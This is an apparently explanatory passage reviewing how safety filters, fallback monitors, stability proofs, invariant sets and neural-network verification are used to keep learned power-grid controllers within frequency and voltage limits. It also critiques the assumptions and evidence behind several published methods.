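Most barrier filters for grids use a simplified model that leaves out the voltage at each substation, so they can't prevent a cascade like the Iberian one. Albustami and colleagues keep the full network equations so that one filter can limit both frequency and voltage. The filter wraps around a grid's existing controllers, and the theory also covers learned controllers whose output varies smoothly with the measurements.

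On a test grid with four generators and no filter, a 5% rise in load pushed voltage out of its permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. With the filter, voltage and frequency both stayed within their limits. On the 39-substation grid, a 20% rise in load over two seconds made the simulation collapse after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With the filter, it did not collapse, although voltage still left the band temporarily.

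The filter was less useful after the loss of a generator. On the smaller grid, frequency fell more than 0.5 Hz below nominal with or without the filter, because the governors couldn't supply enough power. On the larger grid, the existing governors kept frequency within the limit and the filter never had to act.

Albustami and colleagues also check some cases in advance with reachability analysis, which computes an envelope around every path the grid could take for a given range of loads. If the whole envelope lies inside the limits, no load in that range can push the grid past them. Simulating a few cases can't establish this, because it may miss a dangerous one.

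For a 2% rise in load, with a forecast error of 1%, the envelope on the 39-substation grid stayed at least 0.40 Hz inside the frequency limits. The calculation took about eight minutes for 2.5 seconds of grid time. It covers only mild disturbances, where the filter has enough power to meet every condition, and a grid would probably survive most of those without a filter. The method also doesn't yet scale, because the preparatory calculations for a model with 140 substations did not finish in a practical time.

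Computing time is a problem during operation too. The filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. In the severe voltage case it took 15 milliseconds on average, but up to 87 during the steepest part of the disturbance. It spent nearly all of that time evaluating the grid model rather than solving the quadratic program.

### Simulating each action

A barrier filter corrects an action by changing it a little. This doesn't work for switching, because a line is either connected or disconnected. A filter for switching actions can instead simulate the action before anyone carries it out:

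1. Copy the current state of the grid into a simulator.
2. Apply the proposed action and calculate the flow on every line.
3. Pass the action if every line is within its limit.
4. Otherwise, try a list of alternatives, or fall back on a default action.

Researchers often build such filters in Grid2Op, a simulator for training and testing controllers that operate a grid step by step. It calculates power flows and voltages, enforces line and generator limits, and varies the load over time. A run ends early if the grid collapses. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions also use Grid2Op, and many learned controllers for line switching come from them.

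Malik (2026), who argued for a separate check at runtime, tested such a filter in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The filter simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would overload a line. Malik trained the controllers on a small grid with 14 substations and tested them by disconnecting lines on the same grid. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

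| Controller, after line outages | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time, but the most heavily loaded line still averaged 14% over its limit. The filter could only restrict the controller's actions, so it could not prevent overloads caused by outages. After blocking an action, it defaulted to doing nothing, which left an overloaded line overloaded. The controller's only other option was to disconnect another line, which usually pushes more current onto the rest. It could not reconnect a line or change a generator's output.

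In the two-level design, a learned policy picks a goal for the grid's layout and a lower level carries it out. This combination did best and hardly ever needed the filter. The reason is unclear, because the appendix describes the lower level as the safety check itself, so a two-level controller without a filter would differ little from an ordinary learned one.

Malik then tested the controllers on a much larger grid without retraining them. All four versions survived all 200 steps, including the two without a filter, so this test can't show whether the filter prevents collapse. Peak loading averaged 88% for the ordinary controller without the filter and 91% with it. For the two-level controller, it averaged 98% without the filter and 87% with it.

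The paper has other weaknesses. The stress test used 20 runs per controller, and surviving all 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of 14%. Elsewhere the number of runs varies from five to thirty, and the loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. The text still contains a note to the author to replace two of the figures. The paper also reports no result for a controller that always does nothing, which would show how much of the survival was due to the controllers' actions.

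A more general limitation is that a one-step check can approve an action that is harmless now but leaves the grid with no good action two steps later. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. On a grid with 59 lines, a controller that can do nothing or disconnect any one line has 60 choices, which gives 3,600 sequences of two actions. Checking each single choice against the loss of any other line takes about 3,500 simulations. At ten milliseconds each, they would take 35 seconds, which is acceptable for a dispatch decision every five minutes but too slow to arrest a fall in frequency.

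### Fallback controllers

A filter that blocks an action has to replace it with something. Doing nothing is a reasonable default only if it would pass the same check. The replacement can come from a fallback controller, which is a simple, tested controller that takes over when the filter rejects the learned controller's action. For AGC, it could be the conventional formula the operator already uses. For dispatch, it could be an ordinary optimisation program with fixed limits.

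Jin names two common ways to build safety around a learned controller. One is a safety layer that checks the controller's actions, like the filters above. The other is the Simplex design, which combines the learned controller with a fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged, but switches to the fallback before the grid reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it.

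The switching point therefore depends on what the fallback can do. Suppose other limits on the learned controller's actions mean it can leave the 30 GW system at most 1 GW short. A 1 GW shortfall would make frequency fall at 0.21 Hz per second. The monitor checks once a second, and the fallback's battery can supply the missing 1 GW half a second after the order.

In the worst case, frequency crosses the switching point just after a check. It then falls for a full second before the monitor detects the crossing and for another half-second before the battery responds, a total drop of 0.31 Hz. To keep frequency above 49.2 Hz, the monitor has to switch at about 49.52 Hz. If it waited until 49.3 Hz, the fallback would act too late to keep frequency above the limit. The battery must also still be charged, so the learned controller can't be free to use it for something else.

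The Simplex design is cruder than a barrier filter. In the earlier example at 49.4 Hz, the filter changed 0.32 GW and kept the rest of the learned controller's plan, while a switch to the fallback would have discarded the whole plan. But Simplex leaves engineers less to prove. They need to show that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, and that the monitor switches in time, but they do not need to analyse the learned controller.

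The two designs also work well together. A barrier filter can handle ordinary corrections, and the fallback can take over when the filter finds no permitted action or misses its deadline, as the voltage filter would have at its slowest. The fallback should not depend on the filter's computer or grid model, since whatever stopped the filter could otherwise stop the fallback too.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as frequency rose above 49.52 Hz, the learned controller could repeat the action that caused the problem, and control would switch between the learned controller and the fallback every few seconds. Requiring a higher frequency, such as 49.8 Hz held for several minutes, prevents this rapid switching but doesn't fix the learned controller. After a second or third switch, the monitor should therefore leave the fallback in charge until an engineer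 finds the cause.

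## Controllers built to be stable

A safety filter treats the learned controller as an unknown and checks its actions one at a time. Engineers can also restrict the controller's design so that a single proof covers every action it can take. Many of these proofs establish stability, which does not by itself guarantee safety.

### Stable but unsafe

A grid is stable if it returns to a steady balance after a disturbance, and safe if it crosses no limit as it does so. Suppose the 30 GW system with H = 4 s loses 1.5 GW, and governors with 5% droop on 6 GW of machines respond with a time constant of five seconds. Frequency falls to 48.85 Hz after about six seconds, then rises and settles near 49.4 Hz after smaller swings. This response is stable, but it breaks the momentary limit of 49.2 Hz.

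With H = 2 s, the grid is still stable and would settle at the same frequency, but it would first fall to 48.45 Hz, low enough to disconnect customers in Great Britain. A proof of stability would be correct in both cases.

The opposite can happen too. A controller may keep the first dip within the limit and then make frequency swing more and more widely.

### Lyapunov functions

The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of the grid. V works like a measure of surplus energy. It is zero when the grid is in balance and positive otherwise, and it must keep falling until balance returns:

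V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every other state x

Here x is the grid's state and x* is the balanced state. A ball in a bowl behaves this way, because friction drains its energy until it rests at the bottom. The method is useful because it doesn't require simulating the ball's path. The conditions only need to hold throughout a region that the grid doesn't leave.

Take a single generator with a battery beside it. Let w be the frequency's deviation from nominal, and let u(w) be the power the battery absorbs in response:

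M dw/dt = −Dw − u(w)

M stands for inertia and D for the natural damping from loads and governors. With V = ½Mw², the chain rule gives:

dV/dt = −Dw² − w × u(w)

The first term is negative whenever w is not zero. The second term is never positive if the battery absorbs power when frequency is high and supplies it when frequency is low. The exact shape of u(w) doesn't matter, so one short proof covers any controller that meets this condition, including a neural network.

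Unlike a barrier function, V does not encode a frequency floor. It can still help with safety if every state with V below some level lies within the limits. A grid that starts with V below that level then stays within the limits until the next disturbance.

### Responses that only go one way

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) extended this argument to a whole grid. In this design, each inverter measures its local frequency and adjusts its power along a learned curve. The curve must pass through zero and be monotone, which here means the inverter never supplies more power as frequency rises.

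The inverter's response curve must be monotone because frequency may settle away from nominal after a lasting loss of generation. The proof therefore compares the inverter's response at the current frequency with its response at the settling frequency. If the curve is monotone, the difference between the two always pushes the frequency toward the settling value.

Each curve comes from a small network of 20 neurons, each of which adds a bend. Training determines where the bends go and how steep each segment is, but a formula converts the raw weights into slopes that always have the right sign. The guarantee therefore holds for any weights, both during and after training.

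The theorem assumes constant voltages, lossless lines, and an angle of less than 90 degrees between the voltage waves at the two ends of every line. Under these conditions, the grid has exactly one balanced state and returns to it exponentially fast from nearby states. The result does not depend on the grid's inertia or layout, which is an advantage over a barrier filter that relies on an estimate of inertia.

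Cui and colleagues also state that the grid recovers from any starting frequencies if the angles start below 90 degrees. This seems too strong. Their proof shows that V falls while the angles remain below 90 degrees, but generators that start at very different speeds can swing past 90 degrees before V has fallen much.

They tested the controllers on the standard grid with 39 substations and ten generators, using a more detailed simulation than the model in the proof. They scored each controller on its largest frequency deviation and its control effort combined, with lower scores being better. The controllers' scores were on average 11.4% lower than those of the best linear droop settings. After a sudden rise in load, both designs reached about the same maximum deviation, so most of the gain in that test came from using less power.

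An ordinary neural network without the monotone restriction also appeared to train well, but it caused large oscillations in testing. Each training run covered only two seconds of grid time, which may have been too short for training to penalize a growing oscillation much.

This guarantee requires a very simple controller. An inverter with one fixed curve cannot adjust its response to how fast frequency is falling, how much charge remains in its battery or a forecast. The proof also leaves out voltage limits and the fast interactions between inverters' controls, and it does not limit the depth of a dip.

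### Staying inside an invariant set

A second approach proves safety directly. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, note that stability does not guarantee that the constraints hold, and that checking only the next step is not enough. They therefore use an invariant set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever disturbance occurs within stated bounds.

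They developed the method further in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Write down a linear model of the grid, the limits on its state and the largest disturbance to allow for.
2. Search for a linear controller and a large set within the limits that this controller keeps invariant.
3. At each time step, calculate every action that would keep the grid in the set under the worst disturbance.
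4. Let a neural network choose among those actions only.

Suppose frequency in the 30 GW system must stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz. Unpredictable imbalances can reach 0.6 GW either way, and a 1 GW battery receives a command every second. In one second, a 1 GW shortage lowers frequency by 0.21 Hz. At 49.55 Hz, the safe actions are therefore to supply between 0.36 and 1 GW, because with any less the worst shortage would push frequency below 49.5 Hz.

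A linear controller that supplies 1.6 GW per hertz would supply 0.72 GW here. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a formula called a gauge map converts it to a value in the safe range. An output of 0 becomes 0.72 GW, −1 becomes 0.36 GW and 1 becomes 1 GW. The resulting action is therefore always safe, whatever the network's weights.

In this example, the invariant set fills the whole permitted band. With more variables, it is usually smaller because it excludes states like the car moving too fast to stop before the wall.

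By the theorem, the resulting controller keeps the grid in the set as long as the model and the disturbance bound hold. By the same theorem, the design can approximate any controller that preserves the set, so using a linear controller in the second step need not limit the final one. The gauge map is a direct formula, whereas most barrier filters must solve an optimisation problem before every action.

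Tabas and Zhang used a grid with nine substations, three generators and three controllable inverters, and limited angle deviations to 0.1 radians. The learned controller had a lower control cost than the linear one over several test runs with random disturbances, which they show in a graph without giving a percentage. A comparison network trained with a soft penalty stayed within the limit by the end of training but exceeded it in testing.

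The simulation apparently used the same linear equations as the proof, so it could not reveal an error in the model. Engineers can allow for such errors by treating them as extra disturbance, but a larger allowance shrinks the invariant set and leaves fewer safe actions. If imbalances in the example could reach 1.2 GW, more than the battery's power, no invariant set would exist. The guarantee therefore suits everyday variation in load and wind better than the sudden loss of a 1.5 GW unit. A line outage also changes the model, and Tabas and Zhang leave robustness to such changes for later work.

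### Copying an expert under a stability condition

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to copy an expert, an optimisation program that runs offline and knows each disturbance in advance. The program finds the smallest control effort that keeps frequency above a limit. The network has to reproduce the program's commands using only the generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and the speed of a wind turbine's rotor.

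A microgrid is a small local network that can supply itself. In this one, diesel generators set the frequency, and wind turbines help by briefly releasing energy from their spinning rotors.

The stability proof uses the fact that each neuron's output always lies between two straight lines. It covers every network whose neurons stay within those bounds, including the exact network. The Lyapunov function has the form V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the four measurements. Training adjusts the network weights and the matrix P to satisfy an inequality. If the inequality holds, V falls at every step in the linear model of the microgrid.

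The training program alternates between matching the expert and satisfying the inequality, and stops when the remaining mismatch is small. Because some mismatch remains, someone should check the inequality again on the finished weights. Kamal and colleagues also added a dead band that suppresses very small commands, and the inequality does not cover this dead band.

The controller was tested in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The lower frequency limit was 59.5 Hz. After a 0.75 MW imbalance, frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it, making the dip nearly a quarter smaller. In a second test, two controllers each supported a nearby generator without communicating, and both generators stayed within the limit. The stability condition covers only one generator and one turbine, so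 the evidence that the two controllers are stable together comes only from simulation.

A simpler linear controller, trained on one disturbance without a stability condition, kept the first frequency dip within the limit, but frequency then began to diverge. Adding a stability condition made the controller both stable and safe. However, it could not reproduce the expert's commands for disturbances of different sizes, which the neural network did well.

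The proof does not fully support the term "performance-guaranteed" in the title. The inequality ensures stability, but the controller learns to stay within the frequency limit only by copying the expert, which it does imperfectly. In some runs of the simplified model, frequency fell slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues say that load-shedding relays usually wait long enough to ignore such brief dips, and that engineers could set a stricter limit. The stricter limit is the better answer, at least in Europe, where network companies must avoid deliberate delays in those relays.

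### Proving limits after training

All three designs limit which networks an engineer may use. Verification starts from a network that someone has already trained, and searches for the worst thing it can do:

worst violation = the largest c(N(x)) for any x in X

N is the network, X is a range of inputs such as all demand levels from 60% to 100% of nominal, and c measures how far an output is beyond its limit. If the answer is zero, no input in the range breaks the limit, which testing alone cannot establish.

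Most of these networks use neurons that are either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that follows a straight line. Consider a tiny network with two such neurons:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

A quick way to bound u is to bound each neuron separately. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so u is at most 2. If the limit is 1.5, this bound is too loose to prove that u stays within it. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives the exact maximum. Below 1, the second neuron is off and u = x. Above 1, both neurons are on and u = x − (x − 1) = 1. The maximum is therefore 1, which is within the limit.

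Verification programs do the same for networks with hundreds of neurons, splitting the problem until they prove that the limit holds, find an input that violates it, or run out of time. Large networks are hard to verify because the number of possible on-off patterns can double with each added neuron.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) first applied the idea to power systems. It verified networks that classify operating states as safe or unsafe, on grids of up to 162 substations. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that choose generator outputs and found worst cases up to ten times as bad as testing had revealed. These worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, and were reduced by training on a wider range than the network would face in use.

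Those results used simplified, linear equations for the grid. The full equations multiply voltages together, which makes the search much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt that could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-substation grid within five hours, and proposes a faster method. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) runs the check on graphics processors and includes the network equations in it.

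*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) has since reported results for grids of up to 793 substations. The neural networks predict the voltage at every substation, and the program calculates line currents and generator outputs from these voltages. During training, a fast, rough verifier estimates the worst violations, and the training procedure reduces them. A slower, more exact verifier then checks the trained networks. The table gives the largest voltage violations in per unit.

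| Substations | Neurons | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proven bound | Proven bound with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 300 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 450 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 | 750 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

The true worst case is between the test result and the proven bound. A violation of 53 per unit would mean more than 21,000 kV on a 400 kV network, so that figure mostly reflects how loose the bound still was when the calculation ran out of time. Even 0.35 per unit is 140 kV, far too much for an operator to accept, and Giraud and colleagues agree that it may need to be reduced before wide use. Their strongest result is on the smallest grid, where they proved that no demand in the range leads to a predicted line overload.

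Verification-guided training took 42% longer on the largest grid. The network still came within about 1.2% of the optimal cost and ran some 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver. However, its predicted voltages implied power at individual loads that missed the actual demand by 15% on average, compared with 10.5% after ordinary training. This weakens the proof in practice, because the limits hold for the voltages the network predicts, and the real grid will settle at somewhat different ones.

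A second type of network avoids the mismatch by predicting only generator settings and having a conventional power-flow solver calculate the rest. On the 118-substation grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that the network's generator voltage settings always stay within their permitted range. But the solver works by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyze, so the proof does not cover line flows or most voltages.

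This verification work concerns dispatch, a single snapshot of a grid in balance, and does not cover the seconds after a fault. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes worst-case guarantees as intractable for the relation between dispatch, control settings and the damping of oscillations in a planned North Sea wind hub. Verification can be applied to a wider variety of networks than the three designs allow, but for now it covers a narrower range of grid behaviour.

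### Controllers that come with a proof

A proof is more useful if an operator can check it without trusting whoever produced it. The best-known attempt to make this routine is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an argument, which can be checked efficiently, that a controller combined with a model of its surroundings meets its specification. A small, trusted program can quickly check a certificate that an AI might have taken days to find.

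In the microgrid design, for example, finding the matrix P took many rounds of training, but anyone with the finished weights and the model can test the inequality using standard software.

Stability is harder to guarantee on large grids. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She instead proposes neural certificates, in which a second network learns to act as the Lyapunov function. Someone must still verify that this function decreases in every relevant state, which is also a neural network verification problem and would face the same difficulties with size. But checking a candidate function should be much easier than finding one.

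The programme has moved away from grids for the time being. Its original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. It also made cybersecurity the programme's main application area, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA lists cybersecurity as the only part of the programme open for new funding, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

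Ammann still hopes for uses in energy balancing, and some grid research continues. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to train and test AI agents that coordinate flexible devices on local networks, using a platform that could support the gatekeeper approach. The project's listed results include a method for coordinating many devices within network limits.

Even a flawless certificate guarantees only what its specification states. For example, a correct proof that voltage in Spain would never exceed the official limit would not have kept the plant near Granada connected in 2025, because the plant's relay was set to disconnect it at a lower voltage. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. She also calls for monitoring during operation to detect when measurements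 no longer fit the model the proof relies on.

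## Why guarantees weaken near the limits

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions about the grid. In the middle of the safe set, a slightly wrong assumption usually does no harm because the margin is larger than the error, but a controller that minimises cost tends to leave no margin.

Reserve costs money, so a controller that minimizes cost buys only as much as its constraints require. The cheapest permitted state is therefore usually on the edge of the safe set. The exception is a limit that costs nothing to meet, such as a minimum level of inertia on an evening when demand keeps most power stations running anyway.

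Suppose the 30 GW system with H = 4 s must stay above 49.2 Hz after losing a 1.5 GW unit. The formula for the lowest frequency after a fault requires reserve to replace the loss within 5.1 seconds. Faster reserve costs more, so the optimiser picks reserve that takes the full 5.1 seconds, which puts the predicted lowest frequency at exactly 49.2 Hz. If inertia is 10% below the estimate, frequency falls to 49.11 Hz. If the loss is 5% larger than planned, it falls to 49.12 Hz. If errors are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable, a schedule with no margin breaks the limit in about half of such faults.

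Searching through many schedules makes this worse. Suppose 100 schedules would each take frequency down to 49.15 Hz, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz. About 16 of the 100 will pass a check that frequency stays above 49.2 Hz. If those schedules are cheaper than the safe ones because they hold too little reserve, the optimiser will choose one of them.

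The microgrid controller that Kamal and colleagues trained to copy an expert shows the same tendency. Larger imbalances caused deeper frequency dips without the controller, but with it, imbalances of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 MW all took frequency to about 59.5 Hz, the lower limit. Kamal and colleagues rightly call this near-optimal control, but a smaller imbalance no longer leaves a larger margin above the limit.

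### The guarantee as an argument

A typical guarantee says that frequency will stay within its limits if six premises hold:

1. The model describes the grid accurately.
2. Disturbances stay within a stated bound.
3. The controller knows the current state of the grid.
4. The equipment can supply enough power.
5. It can do so fast enough.
6. No other controller works against it.

The mathematics can be flawless and the conclusion still false if one premise fails.

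### Is the model accurate?

Operators usually estimate inertia by adding up the known values for the machines that are running. The total leaves out motors and many small generators, and it is wrong if the list of running machines is wrong. If the estimate is accurate to within 20%, a filter can use the bottom of the range. At 49.4 Hz, with α = 0.5 per second in the barrier condition, it would permit a shortage of 0.38 GW instead of 0.48 GW. This deals with uncertain inertia fairly well, provided the true value lies within the range.

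A filter that measures the rate of change of frequency doesn't need an inertia estimate, but engineers still use a model to choose its settings. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese varied the response lag of their inverter filters in both the simplified design model and a detailed simulation. Neither showed a violation with lags up to about 0.012 seconds. As the lag increased further, violations appeared earlier in the detailed simulation and grew faster, so an engineer who relied on the simplified model would have accepted too long a lag.

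Protection relays are harder to model because they change the grid abruptly. The theory of Albustami and colleagues applies only between such changes. It leaves out dead bands, hard limits on equipment and protection logic, and they designed their test scenarios to avoid the dead bands and hard limits.

Suppose small generators with a total output of 0.3 GW disconnect at 49.4 Hz and the filter's model omits them. A grid running with the permitted shortage of 0.48 GW would then be 0.78 GW short, and its frequency would fall at 0.16 Hz per second instead of 0.10. A relay near Granada, set below the official voltage limit, caused a similar unexpected disconnection in 2025. Once engineers know about a relay, they can add its generators to the planned disturbance or raise the frequency floor above its setting. For unknown relays, the only defences are to survey relay settings and widen the margin.

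### A stability limit missing from the usual constraints

A model can also leave out a type of instability. An inverter measures the grid's voltage wave and times its current to match. That current changes the voltage the inverter measures, especially on a weak grid, where voltage is very sensitive to current. The resulting feedback loop can oscillate even when power, current, voltage and battery charge are all within their limits.

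Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, added this missing limit to a learned controller for a storage unit. Their method has four steps:

1. Inject small test currents at 1 to 100 Hz and calculate the inverter's impedance, which is the ratio of voltage to current at each frequency. Repeat this at many operating points, and train a neural network to predict the impedance.
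2. Compare the inverter's impedance with the grid's using the Nyquist criterion, a standard test of whether oscillations in a feedback loop die out. Label each operating point stable or unstable.
3. Train a second network on these labels, so that it can classify new operating points quickly.
4. When the controller proposes a point that this network classifies as unstable, search for the nearest point it classifies as stable and use that instead.

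The test system was a single storage inverter connected to a grid. In a simulation of 50 control steps, frequency deviated from 50 Hz by up to 0.73 Hz without storage. With storage but no stability check, the largest deviation was 0.40 Hz. Enforcing the stability check increased it by about 9%, to 0.44 Hz.

Liu and colleagues then tested some of the operating points on real hardware, with a programmable power source in place of the grid. At one point that the conventional controller chose without the stability check, the inverter's current was about 20 A, and it oscillated and became distorted. The check moved the inverter to a nearby point at 14.5 A, where the current was steady. This result is good evidence that a list of ordinary limits can be incomplete.

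The evidence for the paper's claim of 100% stability is weaker. The second network was 99.64% accurate on validation data, so it misclassified about one point in 280. Such errors usually cluster near the boundary between stable and unstable points, which is where the search for the nearest stable point ends. The method allows a higher confidence requirement for the network, which moves the chosen point further into the stable region but gives up more power.

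The classifier's inputs are one voltage and two currents, but not the grid's impedance, which changes when a line disconnects. So after an outage the true stable region would change, but the learned one would stay the same until someone measured the grid and retrained the network.

### Are disturbances bounded?

A useful bound on load changes is hard to state. The proof by Albustami and colleagues requires limits on how fast load can change, how fast that rate can change, and so on. They took these limits from a planned 5% rise in load and found that the same limits permitted load to grow to about 4,000 times its normal level in 1.5 seconds. They therefore verified only the mild case described earlier, a planned 2% rise with a 1% forecast error. This bound is realistic for everyday operation but excludes the loss of a generator.

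Grid engineers have long accepted that no bound covers every fault. They plan for the largest single loss and rely on automatic load shedding for anything worse, as happened in Great Britain in 2019. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody claims it makes the grid safe against all faults.

An optimiser partly determines the size of the disturbance. If it raises a power station's output from 1.2 to 1.5 GW, losing that station makes frequency drop 56% further, because the drop grows with the square of the lost output. The bound must therefore be calculated for each proposed schedule instead of being set once a year.

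### Does the controller know the state?

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derive how errors in measurement affect a barrier filter. The error that matters is:

α × (error in frequency) + (error in rate of change)

With α = 0.5 per second, a frequency error of 0.02 Hz contributes only 0.01 Hz per second, while an error of 0.1 Hz per second in the rate of change contributes its full value. In the 30 GW system, 0.1 Hz per second corresponds to 0.48 GW, the entire shortage the filter permits at 49.4 Hz. A faster filter doesn't help, because the bound contains a term proportional to measurement error that remains however quickly the filter responds.

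The rate of change is also hardest to measure during a fault, because of the false readings described earlier. Averaging over half a second removes most of the error but delays the result by about a quarter of a second.

A better remedy is often to wait briefly. If the filter holds its last command for 0.1 seconds after a sudden voltage jump, a frequency that is really falling at 0.31 Hz per second drops only 0.03 Hz during that time. Taking the median of several sensors' readings also helps, but only if the sensors are far enough apart that one switching event doesn't disturb them all.

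### Is there enough power?

Suppose the grid is in balance at 49.4 Hz, where the filter permits a shortage of 0.48 GW. It then loses 1.5 GW and has 1 GW of fast reserve. With all of the reserve running, the grid is still 0.50 GW short, so no admissible action exists. The shortage exceeds the permitted level by only 0.02 GW at first, but that level shrinks as frequency falls. Unless governors respond in time, frequency reaches the 49.2 Hz floor in 1.9 seconds.

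The outcome is worse if the controller was already running the grid 0.48 GW short, as the filter allowed. The shortfall after the fault would then be 0.98 GW, and frequency would reach the floor in one second.

Albustami and colleagues' filter ran short of power in this way when their smaller test grid lost a generator. By their figures, it reduced the largest frequency deviation only from about 0.66 to 0.62 Hz, still above the 0.5 Hz limit.

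In a similar test by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, inverters at two substations reached their power limits, and frequency at one substation left its permitted band. Each inverter capped its command at its own limit. Because the inverters did not communicate, those with spare capacity received no signal to make up the difference.

This premise is easier to secure than most, because a program can check it before any fault occurs:

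fast reserve ≥ largest loss + present shortage

The grid in the example needs the full 1.5 GW of reserve, unless slower reserve is certain to arrive in time. Although 1.02 GW would satisfy the barrier condition at the moment of the fault, the permitted shortage falls to zero at the frequency floor, so any part of the loss that stays uncovered eventually takes frequency there. If the reserve is a battery, the check must include its charge as well as its power rating.

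### Is the response fast enough?

Suppose measurement takes 0.1 seconds, communication and calculation take 0.2, and the battery takes another 0.2 to respond. During this 0.5-second delay, frequency falling at 0.31 Hz per second drops by 0.16 Hz. To keep frequency from falling below 49.2 Hz, the controller must therefore send its order by the time frequency reaches 49.36 Hz. If the inertia constant H is 2 s instead of 4 s, frequency drops by 0.31 Hz during the same delay, and the controller must send the order by 49.51 Hz.

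A delay can also make the control loop unstable. *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025), a paper on grids with many inverters, describes how to calculate the delay margin, the longest delay a simple loop can tolerate. It is the loop's phase margin divided by its gain crossover frequency. For batteries that supply K gigawatts per hertz of deviation, with no other lags or damping, this gives:

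longest delay = π / (2k), where k = f0 × K / (2HS)

With K = 10 GW per hertz and H = 4 s, k is 2.1 per second and the loop can tolerate a delay of up to 0.75 seconds. With H = 2 s, the limit falls to 0.38 seconds. A controller with a 0.5-second delay would therefore be stable on a winter evening with H = 4 s but cause growing oscillations on a sunny spring afternoon with H = 2 s.

Testing only the longest expected delay isn't enough either. One system in the same paper became unstable as the delay grew, then became stable again at a delay of one second.

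The barrier condition can also lapse slightly between updates if a filter updates at intervals. Albustami and colleagues show that the resulting violation is at most proportional to the interval divided by the product of the α values for all the layers between the command and the protected quantity. With three layers at α = 0.5, dividing by this product multiplies the bound by eight. A gentle filter, which has smaller α values, is therefore more sensitive to small lapses than a strict one.

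Engineers can measure a steady delay and allow for it, for example by having the filter predict the state of the grid half a second ahead. If the delay varies, they have to plan for the longest delay and test shorter ones too. Running the filter inside the inverter avoids the communication delay.

### Do other controllers interfere?

Suppose one company connects batteries that supply 10 GW per hertz with a delay of 0.5 seconds. Its engineers correctly prove that the control loop is stable, since it can tolerate a delay of up to 0.75 seconds. A second company then connects identical batteries with an identical proof. Together the batteries supply 20 GW per hertz, which lowers the tolerable delay to 0.38 seconds. The actual delay is still 0.5 seconds, so the grid oscillates. Both proofs are valid only under the assumption that the other company's controller is absent.

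The problem can be avoided. The monotone controllers of Cui and colleagues have a proof that covers all the inverters together, although it leaves out delays. The two microgrid controllers of Kamal and colleagues also worked side by side in simulation. A grid operator could cap the total response in gigawatts per hertz and give each company a share. The cap would have to reflect the lowest expected inertia, so on most days the grid would use less fast response than it safely could.

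### When the filter and the policy disagree

A learned policy can also repeatedly undo its safety filter's corrections. Suppose the policy saves fuel by supplying less power than the grid needs, and the filter overrides it. By the next step the safety margin has recovered, so the filter allows the policy's action, which uses up the margin again. If the filter overrides every other command and commands come every four seconds, the batteries switch back and forth 10,800 times a day. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which policies trained without accounting for their filter caused this kind of oscillation, called chattering.

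The usual remedy is to train the policy with the filter on. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal when trained this way, and then used with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that is always safe. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible invariant set.

The idea was tested on a simulated robot car with two tasks. One filter simulated each action and checked that the car could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods that used no filter. Policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one.

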